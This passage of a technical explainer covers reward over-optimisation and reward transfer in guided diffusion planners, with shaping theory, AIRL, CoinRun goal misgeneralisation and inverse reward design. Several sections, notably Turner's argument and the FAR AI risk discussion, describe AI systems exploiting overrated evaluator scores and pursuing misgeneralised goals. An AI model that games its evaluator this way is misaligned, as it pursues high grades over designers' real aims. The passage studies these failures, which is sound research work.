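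Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that reward errors depend on true quality. They searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so they can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

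Capping the score prevents this failure, because a score with an upper limit can't have a heavy tail. But the cap can introduce its own error if the true reward has extreme values. They point out that a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to an enormous one.

### Should a system search for plans that an evaluator likes?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether anyone should build powerful systems that work this way. Alex Turner argues against designs in which one part proposes plans, another grades them, and the system's aim is a high grade. The argument has four premises:

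1. The designer wants good outcomes, but the search looks for high grades.
2. Any realistic evaluator overrates some plans.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can find and correct every plan that the evaluator overrates.
4. A strong enough search will find overrated plans and prefer them to good ones.

Turner concludes that such a search works against its own evaluator. In a discussion of *Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner objects to optimising a grader's output but not to planning itself, and proposes a system that cares about the outcome directly. A system that wanted diamonds, for example, would have a reason to avoid plans that merely fooled it into expecting diamonds.

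One could reply to the fourth premise that a generative model proposes a few plausible plans and never searches the whole space. Whether this reply works depends on the rule for selecting a plan. Suppose the generator produces a disastrously overrated plan once in a billion draws. Best-of-50 returns it at most once in 20 million uses, and a 0.1-quantilizer at most once in 100 million. But sampling from the reward-tilted distribution with $\beta = 0.05$ could return it about a third of the time if that plan scored 1 and all others scored near 0.

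Gradient guidance has no fixed limit of this kind. A 24-waypoint route has 48 coordinates, and shifting the mean of each by one standard deviation makes the route at the new centre about 26 billion times as likely as before. With strong gradient guidance, a designer therefore can't rely on the generator to exclude implausible plans.

Plausible plans can also be bad. The generator proposes glass routes on 1% of draws, and no rule needs an exhaustive search to find them. Critics of the plausible-plans reply similarly argue that if a system considers only three plans, its safety depends on how it came up with them.

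Another reply is that evaluators can improve along with generators, which weakens the second and third premises. Better evaluators do allow more search. If a new critic halves the average hidden cost of the plans it overrates, a quantilizer can halve $q$ and keep the same guarantee. But training the generator on the plans that the search selects, as Liang and colleagues did with their diffusion planner, can undo this gain. Three rounds of training on the output of a 0.1-quantilizer could make an overrated plan up to 1,000 times as likely. To offset this, the evaluator would need to improve on exactly those plans.

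According to FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), exploitation is more likely when the evaluator's output directly trains the main system, when the main system understands its own situation, and when it has more computation to spend on finding an exploit. The risk is therefore low for a fixed route generator with a best-of-14 sampler and high for a capable agent trained for a long time against one evaluator.

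Critics also doubt that the alternative avoids the problem, since a system's values could be subtly wrong in the same way as an evaluator's grades. Turner answers that such values guide the search instead of being its target, so they don't have to be right about every possible plan. That difference is real, but the proposal doesn't yet give a designer a rule to test against the four above. Turner's argument is convincing against unlimited maximisation and strong gradient guidance, but much weaker against a rule that limits how far it can raise any plan's probability, provided the generator rarely proposes the plans that the evaluator overrates.

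### Setting the strength of the search

The designer can't derive the right setting from theory, because it depends on errors they haven't measured. The reliable method is to try several settings on tasks held out from the training of both the generator and the reward, and score the results with the true reward.

1. Collect tasks from the environment where the system will work, and put some aside for a final check.
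2. For each tuning task, draw a large pool of unguided candidates and compute their learned rewards.
3. Simulate each setting of N, $q$ or $\beta$ by drawing repeatedly from the pool, and get the true reward of the candidates that it selects.
4. Plot the average true reward and the average learned reward against the strength of the search, starting from no guidance at all.
5. Choose the weakest setting whose true reward is within one standard error of the best.
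6. Run that setting on the tasks set aside.

Huang and colleagues worked this way, with about 20,000 answers per question and 50 simulated searches at each setting. Comparing many settings takes little compute because the generator runs only once, to build the pool. Guidance strength, however, changes the plans, so new ones must be generated for each value. A coarse grid, with each value about three times the last, is a sensible start because Janner and colleagues needed values a thousand times apart on different tasks.

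In the glass example, with 400 tuning tasks, the measured success rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points near its peak. Searching over 11 candidates succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 83% for 14. That difference is within the standard error, so the designer would choose 11. This also cuts the share of trips that end at the partition from 13% to 10%, which matters if collisions are worse than other failures.

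The designer should stop expanding the search when the learned-reward curve keeps rising but the true-reward curve stays flat, because the extra search is then finding only errors. The designer should not extend the curves beyond the tested range, because results from small searches are compatible with very different results from large ones. The pool also should not be too small. A pool of 100 routes has a 37% chance of containing no glass route, and simulated searches on it would then look safe at any N.

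The final check is needed because choosing the best of several settings has the same selection effect as choosing the best of several candidates. If the tasks vary a lot in difficulty, one setting may be too strong for some and too weak for others, so it helps to plot easy and hard tasks separately. A new generator, reward model or environment can move the peak, and the designer then has to tune again.

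## Why a reward that works in one environment fails in another

Retuning the search does not help if the reward is wrong in the new environment. Suppose the office robot moves to a hospital with a learned reward that worked well in the office, and now drives badly at every search strength. The reward may depend on the office's dynamics, so that it still scores actions by the effects they had there. It may rely on a feature that accompanied success in the office without causing it, such as a blue carpet that surrounded every dock. Or the hospital may contain something that nobody tested the reward on, as happened with the glass partition.

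### A reward that has absorbed the old dynamics

Suppose the robot is at a junction where "left" leads to the dock and "right" leads to a dead end, and an expert driver always chooses "left". A learned reward that gives 1 to "left" and 0 to "right" explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, and so does a reward that gives 1 for arriving at the dock.

A technician then reconnects the motors the wrong way round, which swaps the two actions. The table gives the success rates of best-of-4, assuming the generator proposes each action half the time and the planner correctly predicts where each action now leads.

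| Reward | Environment 1 | Environment 2 (actions swapped) |
|---|---|---|
| None (one random proposal) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 for choosing "left" | 94% | 6% |
| 1 for reaching the dock | 94% | 94% |

The two rewards are equally good in environment 1, so no test there can tell them apart. In environment 2, searching more with the action-based reward makes failure more likely, because the robot succeeds only if all N proposals are "right".

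The reward for reaching the dock also depends on an up-to-date planner. Diffuser generates states and actions together, so a version trained in environment 1 would still produce plans in which "left" leads to the dock. The state-based reward would score those plans highly, and the robot would drive into the dead end. If the building is unchanged, a designer using a planner like Diffusion Veteran, which plans only states, would need new training data only for the network that works out the actions.

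### Return predictors in a changed environment

A return predictor combines reward with dynamics by design. Suppose the robot loses a point for every second until it reaches the dock. On wheels, it takes 20 seconds through the polished corridor and 30 through the carpeted one, so an accurate return predictor scores the routes at −20 and −30. The designer then replaces the wheels with legs, which slip on the polished floor. That route now takes 45 seconds, while the carpeted one still takes 30. The old predictor still scores the polished corridor higher, so a robot that follows it arrives 15 seconds later than it could.

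Losing a point per second is still the right reward. The predictor fails because its estimates of how long each route takes are out of date.

Some return predictors depend on the environment's dynamics more than others. A predictor given a noise-free plan that reaches the dock could in principle just add up the rewards along it. A predictor that scores noisy plans, or estimates reward beyond the end of the plan, also has to rely on what usually happened in the training environment.

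Janner and colleagues note that one trajectory model can serve several tasks in the same environment, because it does not contain the reward. The model can therefore be used with a new reward in that environment, but this doesn't mean that a return predictor trained there is safe to use in a different environment.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies a basic difficulty, which is that many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere does so, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

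Ng and Russell suggest preferring rewards that separate the observed behaviour as clearly as possible from the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes another of their rules, a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. Rules like these exclude the all-zero reward, but they can't determine which reward is right in the junction example, because both rewards are equally simple and both put the expert's choice ahead by one point.

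Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which plan is best, although sampling from the same reward-tilted distribution then requires doubling $\beta$ too.

Another change that keeps the best behaviour the same is *potential-based shaping*. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that a designer can replace a reward $r$ with

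$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing the optimal policy. Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less if it is below 1. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number.

For example, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the dock in metres, with $\gamma = 1$. The robot then gains a point for each metre it moves closer and loses one for each metre it moves away. If it starts 10 metres from the dock and arrives there, the bonuses add up to 10 points whichever way it goes. In general, a plan of $T$ steps gains

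$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because all the potentials in between cancel. Every plan that starts in the same place and ends at the dock, where $\Phi$ is zero, therefore gets the same bonus. The reward-tilted distribution over such plans doesn't change either. But plans that stop in different places get different bonuses, so shaping can change how a planner ranks plans that end before the dock.

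Shaping can greatly speed up learning, but the bonus must take the right form. If the designer rewards each metre towards the dock and forgets to penalise moving away, the robot can collect points forever by driving in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also prove that no other bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

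### How shaping breaks when the dynamics change

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this matters for transfer. Demonstrations cannot show whether a learned reward is the true one or a shaped version. A reward that depends only on the state and the action can include shaping only by assuming a next state. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to in training, the learned reward may be

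$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

When the dynamics change, this formula still uses the potential of the state that the action led to before. The bonuses no longer cancel, so the best plan can change.

The paper's example has three states. From the start state S, action $a$ leads to A and action $b$ leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. It gains a point when it returns from A and loses one when it returns from B. With $\gamma = 1$ and potentials of 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B, shaping moves these rewards one step earlier.

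| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ from S | 0 | 1 |
| Action $b$ from S | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | 1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

Each round trip earns the same total under both rewards, so $a$ is the best action under both. If $a$ and $b$ then swap destinations, the shaped reward still gives a point for $a$, so the agent visits B on every trip and loses a point of true reward each time.

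The advantage, which Foffano and colleagues used to guide a planner, is an extreme case. Fu and colleagues show that with deterministic dynamics and a true reward $r(s)$, the advantage under the best policy is

$$A^*(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under that policy. This is the true reward shaped with the value function as the potential. It scores each action against the best one in the training environment, so using it elsewhere mostly means imitating the old behaviour.

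### When a reward on states can be recovered

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues propose, tries to separate the reward from the shaping. It trains a network to distinguish the expert's moves from those of a learner, while the learner tries to become indistinguishable from the expert. The network's score has two parts:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

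The reward $g$ depends only on the current state, so it can't favour an action for its usual effect. The function $h$ can absorb the shaping. After training, the designer keeps $g$ and discards $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward, apart from an added constant, under four conditions:

1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. The dynamics are deterministic.
3. All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains.
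4. Training reaches its ideal solution, with demonstrations from an optimal expert.

To see why the states have to be linked, suppose every corridor in the training building leads only to rooms and every room leads only to corridors. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a learned reward could add 0.9 to every corridor and subtract 1 from every room without affecting the best behaviour, because this is shaping with a potential of 0 in corridors and 1 in rooms. In a building where the robot can wait in a corridor, the same reward would give it an extra 0.9 per step for waiting there. If waiting had been possible in the training building, the expert's behaviour would have ruled this reward out.

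Fu and colleagues also state that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state, which is too strong for rewards that take the next state into account. If $\Phi(s')$ is computed from the state the robot actually reaches, the bonuses cancel under any dynamics. The paper's counterexample instead uses a reward that depends on the action.

Two experiments tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. One moved the wall in a small maze to block the old path. The other shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot.

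| What the robot used in the changed environment | Maze | Disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| The old policy, copied by imitation | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The reward that depended on both states and actions did about as badly in the maze as reusing the old policy. Restricting the reward to states almost eliminated the loss in the maze, but in the test with disabled legs it scored less than half as much as the true reward. The restriction is not enough by itself. An earlier IRL method that judges whole trajectories scored −41.8 and −43.4 with a state-only reward, probably because it performed badly even in the original environments.

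### Tasks that a reward on states cannot express

A state-only reward gives the same score to any two actions that lead to the same state. Suppose the robot can open a door by pressing the handle or by ramming it. If the state records only the robot's position and whether the door is open, both actions get the same score, so best-of-N does not favour pressing the handle over ramming. The designer can add the force of impact to the state, but only after realising that force matters and giving the robot a way to measure it.

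Restricting the reward to states can lower performance even when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward based on states and actions and 892 with one based on states only. A designer who expects no change in dynamics may therefore do better with a reward based on both, even though it transfers less well.

Rewards on states and actions can still transfer to some environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations from one environment leave part of the reward undetermined, however many the designer collects. That part includes shaping and the rewards of states the robot can't reach. The reward transfers if the new environment depends mostly on the part the demonstrations did determine. Demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments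 can remove the ambiguity.

### When a feature only accompanies success

A learned score can also fail when the dynamics stay the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game. An agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The game generates many levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

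When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal.

An agent can often get the coin without having learned to seek it, so counting coins can hide the problem. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent that could not see the coin still got it in 55.50%, because it often ran into the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference may arise because the standard agent is better at avoiding hazards.

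More training levels of the same kind would not help, because the coin would still be at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. A separate study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

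A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese it had to find was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training improved the results, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

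The misleading feature can also be something the agent needs to earn its reward. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned points only for opening them. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

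The most relevant result for guided search concerns the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. The researchers compared its estimates on 950 CoinRun images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference. A planner that used this critic to compute step values would favour plans that reach the end wall, even though the critic was trained on a correct reward.

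The critic and the policy had also learned different goals. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. Correcting the critic may therefore not be enough if the generator has itself learned the wrong behavior.

### Telling a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal

A badly written reward could also make an agent run past the coin. To check for this, the designer can use the training reward to score the agent's behaviour in the new environment. If the reward gives 10 points for the coin, the agent scores poorly, so the reward is right and the agent learned the wrong goal. If the reward gives 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, the agent scores well, so the reward is wrong.

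The repair depends on whether the reward was wrong. The coin reward was already correct, so rewriting it would not help. The agent needs training levels where reaching the coin and reaching the end require different behaviour.

In guided search, the cause of the failure also depends on which score the search uses. A planner that checks for the coin in a simulator is unaffected by the critic's mistake, but it can still fail from poor coverage if its generator learned from levels with the coin at the end and almost never proposes a detour. A planner that searches with the critic uses a wrong score, even though the critic was trained on the right reward. Replacing the critic with the coin reward, then counting detours among the unguided plans, would show whether the critic or the generator caused the failure.

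### Situations that the designer never considered

Hand-written rewards, like the critic that had never seen glass, can fail when an environment contains something new. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who expects a robot to encounter dirt paths and grass. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't account for, and drives through it because that route is shorter.

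*Inverse reward design* treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants only in the training environments. In its example, those environments contain dirt and grass but no lava. A penalty for lava would not have changed behaviour there, so its absence from the reward is not evidence that lava is safe.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

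$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp(b\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each feature, such as a type of ground, and $\tilde w$ is the list the designer wrote. $\tilde\phi$ is how much of each feature the robot meets on average when it plans with $\tilde w$ in the training environment. $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before taking the written reward into account, and $b$ sets how well the method assumes the designer writes rewards. $Z(w)$ corrects for how well other rewards the designer could have written would have done if $w$ were the true weights. If the training environment contains no lava, the weight on lava affects neither the exponent nor $Z(w)$, so it stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

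Suppose the office robot loses a point per step and finds an unfamiliar mat across the short route to the dock. The short route takes six steps, two of them on the mat, and the long route takes ten. The mat's weight in the reward could be −10, 0 or 10, each equally likely.

| Weight on the mat | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
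| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

The written reward doesn't mention the mat, which is the same as giving it a weight of 0, so a robot that follows the reward literally chooses the short route. Averaging over the possible weights leads to the same choice, because the average doesn't reflect how uncertain the weight is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case, which favours the long route. They found that taking the worst weight separately at each step was more reliable than using one worst-case reward for the whole route.

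This caution can also make the robot miss rewards. If the mat turns out to be a charging pad worth 10 points per step, the robot has given up 24 points by avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and suggest asking the designer about unfamiliar cases.

With this method, a robot in a simulated grid world reliably avoided lava when it could recognise each type of ground. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava. The written reward relied on one sensor, but the cautious robot chose a target that both sensors recognised. The method can therefore protect against relying on a feature that merely accompanied success in training, if the doubtful features are identified.

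The method worked less well when a classifier first labelled the ground as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the reward did not use the original sensor readings. The critic that treats glass as open floor would cause a similar problem, because once the partition has the wrong label, nothing marks it as unfamiliar.

The method also assumes that one of the possible rewards is close to the true one, and its experiments use only rewards that are weighted sums of features. A guided planner could use a simpler version that scores each plan with several rewards that fit the training data equally well, then ranks each plan by its lowest score. This would help with the glass partition only if at least one of those rewards gave glass routes a low score.

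### A driving study across eight domains

In *Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned diffusion planners to study how a reward affects them across driving conditions. They used eight operational design domains, the sets of conditions that a driving system is meant to handle. The study covered two driving systems with different sensors and planner networks. The reward measured safety, efficiency, comfort and real-time performance in closed loop, where the planner's choices affect what happens next.

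The gains in driving performance were within the variation between training runs with different random seeds. This doesn't rule out a small improvement. For example, if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing five runs with five others gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, which could easily hide a gain of 1 point.

The generator may also be the cause. *PlannerRFT* (2026) argues that diffusion planners often fail to produce varied trajectories suited to each scene, which limits how much they can learn from an informative reward.

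The driving study found a consistent pattern in the reward gradient, the direction in which the reward changes the planner's weights during fine-tuning. The researchers associate the part that was similar across domains with general knowledge of geometry, and the parts specific to each domain with the denoising process. When they intervened on the network's internal activity, Singapore and Pittsburgh showed opposite patterns, with a correlation of −0.96. The gradients also suggested giving the domain-specific parts twice as much capacity as the shared part, and tests of different splits on both driving systems supported that ratio.

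This is evidence that some of what a planner learns from a reward is useful across domains and some is local. It can't be used to judge whether the reward itself transfers, because the gradient also depends on the planner, the roads and the traffic. Cars drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Pittsburgh, so a reward for staying in the correct lane could push a planner in opposite directions in the two cities even if the reward transferred perfectly. A direct test would be to learn a reward in some domains, keep it fixed and plan with it in others. The study also doesn't show that separating the shared and local parts makes a planner better, because driving did not measurably improve.

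The researchers also built a differentiable scorer that exactly reproduces the scores of nuPlan, a driving benchmark. They found a trade-off between matching a yes-or-no safety score and providing a gradient that can correct unsafe plans. A shorter abstract of *Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback*, which mentions four domains instead of eight, makes the stronger claim that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning has no stable end point with any continuous reward that is zero on exactly the safe trajectories.

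The researchers propose a smooth approximation of the driving score, combined with a penalty based on exact safety margins. The approximation gives the planner a gradient to follow, but it could itself transfer poorly. If tuned on wide roads, it may fail to separate safe plans from unsafe ones in narrow streets.

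## Building a reward that works in several environments

Suppose the designer wants one reward that works for the robot in the office, a hospital and a warehouse. Methods for building it differ mainly in the data they need. One needs an expert to demonstrate the task in several buildings. Others need only recordings from a single building, a judge model with broad knowledge of the world, or measurements of how the dynamics vary.

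### Learning from experts in different environments

In the junction example, the expert's choice of "left" fits a reward for going left and a reward for reaching the dock equally well. One more demonstration, recorded after the technician swaps the motors, rules out the first reward because the expert now chooses "right".

The same reasoning works with numbers if the expert sometimes picks the worse action. Suppose the probability of each action is proportional to $e$ raised to the total reward it brings. An expert who heads for the dock 88% of the time then values that choice 2 points above the other, since $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$. Let $D$ and $E$ be the rewards for the dock and the dead end, and let $L$ and $R$ be any rewards for the actions "left" and "right" themselves. The demonstrations before and after the swap give

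$$(D + L) - (E + R) = 2, \qquad (D + R) - (E + L) = 2$$

Adding the equations gives $D - E = 2$, and subtracting them gives $L = R$. The expert therefore values the dock and is indifferent between the actions themselves. Either of the original equations alone fits infinitely many combinations of the four rewards.

Experts' time is expensive, so it helps to know which environment to use next. Villin and colleagues propose a method that chooses from a fixed list of environments. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$, and that the designer knows how random the expert's choices are. The information that environment $P$ offers about the weights is

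$$H_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V_P^*(\theta)$$

where $V_P^*(\theta)$ is the value of the best behaviour in $P$, including a bonus for varied choices. This second derivative is large in directions where a small change in the weights would noticeably alter the expert's behaviour, so a few demonstrations are enough to pin those directions down. It is zero for shaping and for rewards in places the robot can't reach. The designer then works in two phases:

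1. Record the expert in each environment in turn until the estimate of the weights is fairly reliable.
2. Add up the information from all the demonstrations so far. For each environment, find the direction in which it would add the most relative to that total.
3. Record the next demonstration in the environment with the largest relative gain.
4. Estimate the weights again and return to step 2.

With a single weight, the relative gain is the information an environment offers about that weight divided by the information the demonstrations have already supplied. If the environment offers 4 units and the demonstrations have supplied 2, the gain is 2. After one demonstration there, the total is 6 and the gain falls to 0.67. An environment that offers only 1 unit about another weight can still be the better choice if the demonstrations have supplied just 0.2 units about that weight, because its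 gain is 5.

Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ demonstrations, the regret in the worst environment on the list is at most about

$$\frac{d_*\,d_U}{n}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in the weights that the listed environments can reveal, and $d_*$ is a similar number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The length of the list does not appear, although a longer list needs a longer first phase. If the designer simply cycles through the environments, the proof gives a bound with the length of the list in place of $d_U$. With 100 environments and 10 directions, that bound is ten times larger. In a building that isn't on the list, the regret can also include a part that no number of demonstrations in the listed environments will reduce.

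The researchers tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The ten training environments either differed from one another about equally or included some that were much more unusual than others.

| Method | Equally different | Unequally different |
|---|---|---|
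| Copying the expert's behaviour from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Reward learned by cycling through all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Active choice after a first phase of cycling | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the environments were equally different, almost all of the improvement came from their variety, and actively choosing among them added little. Active choice helped much more when some environments were unusual. In the first two rows, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than copying the expert.

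In a test on 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start reached the same regret with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. The guarantee does not cover this version because it skips the first phase. The version with the first phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These were informative because the expert wandered at random, showing that all reachable squares were equally valuable.

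These experiments used worlds small enough for exact calculations. The method also has to solve every environment it learns from, which would be slow for a real robot. Its main weakness is that it can't learn the weight on a feature missing from all the listed environments. If none of the buildings contains glass, for example, the expert never has to avoid it, so the weight on glass stays unknown.

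### Comparing an expert generator with an ordinary one

A designer may have many recordings from one environment, some by expert drivers and others by ordinary ones. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) trains one diffusion model on each kind of recording and learns a reward from the difference between the two models.

Let $p_1$ be the ordinary model's distribution over plans and $p_2$ the expert model's. Suppose the experts' plans follow the reward-tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$, so that $p_2(\tau) = p_1(\tau)\,e^{\rho(\tau)}/Z$. Taking logarithms gives the *relative reward*:

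$$\rho(\tau) = \log p_2(\tau) - \log p_1(\tau) + \log Z$$

In the three-route example, the generator's probabilities for A, B and C were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and tilting by the true reward changed them to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is 0.77 below the true reward (0, 1 and 2), and subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change which route is best.

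Computing the probability of a whole route is difficult, but a diffusion model already estimates the slope of its logarithm. The slope is the predicted noise divided by the noise's standard deviation, with the sign reversed. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two models' slopes for a plan with $k$ denoising steps left, then

$$\nabla \rho(\tau^k, k) = s_2(\tau^k, k) - s_1(\tau^k, k)$$

For a noisy plan, the tilt multiplies the probability by the average of $e^{\rho}$ over the plan's possible completions, so the function with this slope is the exact step value, up to a constant. This is an advantage over a return predictor, which learns average rewards.

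Nuti and colleagues prove that, for two given models, only one correction turns the ordinary model's whole denoising process into the expert's. Trained networks have errors, so the difference between the two models' outputs may not be the slope of any function. The researchers therefore train a reward network whose slope is as close to that difference as possible. They add noise to a recorded trajectory, run both diffusion models on it, and adjust the reward network to reduce the mismatch. This needs no simulator or further interaction with the environment.

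For the navigation test, they trained 32 expert models, one for each of eight goals in four mazes. The learned reward was highest at the true goal in 78% of cases. In three locomotion tasks, they used the learned rewards to steer a planner trained on poor recordings. Its average score rose from 27.8 to 32.4, mostly because its score on a walking task rose from 28.2 to 38.4. Steering with a network trained only to distinguish ordinary trajectories from expert ones left the average at about 27.8.

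The same rewards also improved a stronger planner that was not used to train them, from 71.4 to 78.8. This shows that a relative reward can work with a new generator. The environment was the same, however, so the test does not show whether the reward works under new dynamics.

A relative reward can also leave out something important. If ordinary drivers avoid glass as reliably as experts do, the two models treat glass the same way, and the relative reward doesn't penalise routes that cross it. This omission is harmless with the original generator, which rarely proposes such routes, but another generator may propose them often. A relative reward can also include something irrelevant if the two sets of recordings differ in more than the drivers' skill. If the experts drove robots with legs and the ordinary drivers used wheels, the relative reward would favour routes that suit legs.

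In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe another way to build a reward from a diffusion model. They add a small scoring network to a pretrained image generator and train it on about 800,000 human comparisons. They add the same noise to both images in a pair and treat the human's preference as less certain when there is more noise. In their formula, a reward difference of 0.2 means a 92% chance of preferring the higher-scoring image when both are clean, but only 58% when half of each is noise. The resulting model clearly beat earlier diffusion-based rewards and came close to the best vision-language models with much less compute. Its broad training may help with unfamiliar images, but the human comparisons contain no information about how a robot's actions change the world.

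### Learning a reward by steering a planner

Expert recordings may be too scarce to train a second diffusion model. In a master's thesis at University College London, Oliveira (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Generative Planning Models in Trajectory Space*, learns a reward with one diffusion planner and as few as eight or nine expert trajectories. The planner is Diffuser, trained on ordinary recordings and then left unchanged. Training the reward repeats four steps:

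1. Take a short piece of an expert trajectory and start a plan from the same state.
2. Denoise the plan with gradient guidance from the current reward network.
3. Measure how far the first few steps of the plan are from the expert's.
4. Adjust the reward network to reduce that distance.

The thesis compares three measures of distance. The first is the squared error between a plan and the matching expert trajectory. The other two compare batches of plans with batches of expert trajectories using a kernel, a formula for how similar two trajectories are. One uses a Gaussian kernel and the other a Matérn kernel.

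To test the learned reward, Oliveira scores the same trajectories with the learned and true rewards and computes a distance based on the correlation $c$ between the two sets of scores. The standard formula is $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, so perfectly correlated scores give 0 and uncorrelated scores give about 0.71. To test the resulting behaviour, Oliveira measures the true return when the planner follows the learned reward. The environments are a small maze, a large maze and HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. In the table, AIRL is the adversarial method described earlier, which trains its own policy instead of steering Diffuser.

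| Method | Small maze: return | Distance | Large maze: return | Distance | Running: return | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser without guidance | 2,710 | | 14,156 | | 276 | |
| Diffuser with the true reward | 3,570 | | 22,694 | | | |
| Squared error | 3,578 | 0.69 | 14,640 | 0.66 | −39 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian kernel | 3,564 | 0.65 | 16,150 | 0.65 | −33 | 0.81 |
| Matérn kernel | 3,557 | 0.46 | 14,958 | 0.66 | −20 | 0.70 |
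| AIRL | 3,724 | 0.72 | 18,575 | 0.70 | 1,298 | 0.76 |

The steering method failed on the running task by both measures. The learned rewards were nearly uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the true reward, and following them was far worse than using no guidance. In the large maze, the Gaussian version was best on both measures, though its lead in distance was tiny.

In the small maze, the Matérn reward has a correlation of about 0.58 with the true reward by the standard formula, while the squared-error reward has a correlation of only about 0.05. Yet both led to almost the same return as the true reward did, so a better reward could hardly have helped. AIRL's reward was further from the true one, but its return was higher. Oliveira attributes this to Diffuser's training recordings, which pull its plans towards ordinary driving even when the reward favours something else.

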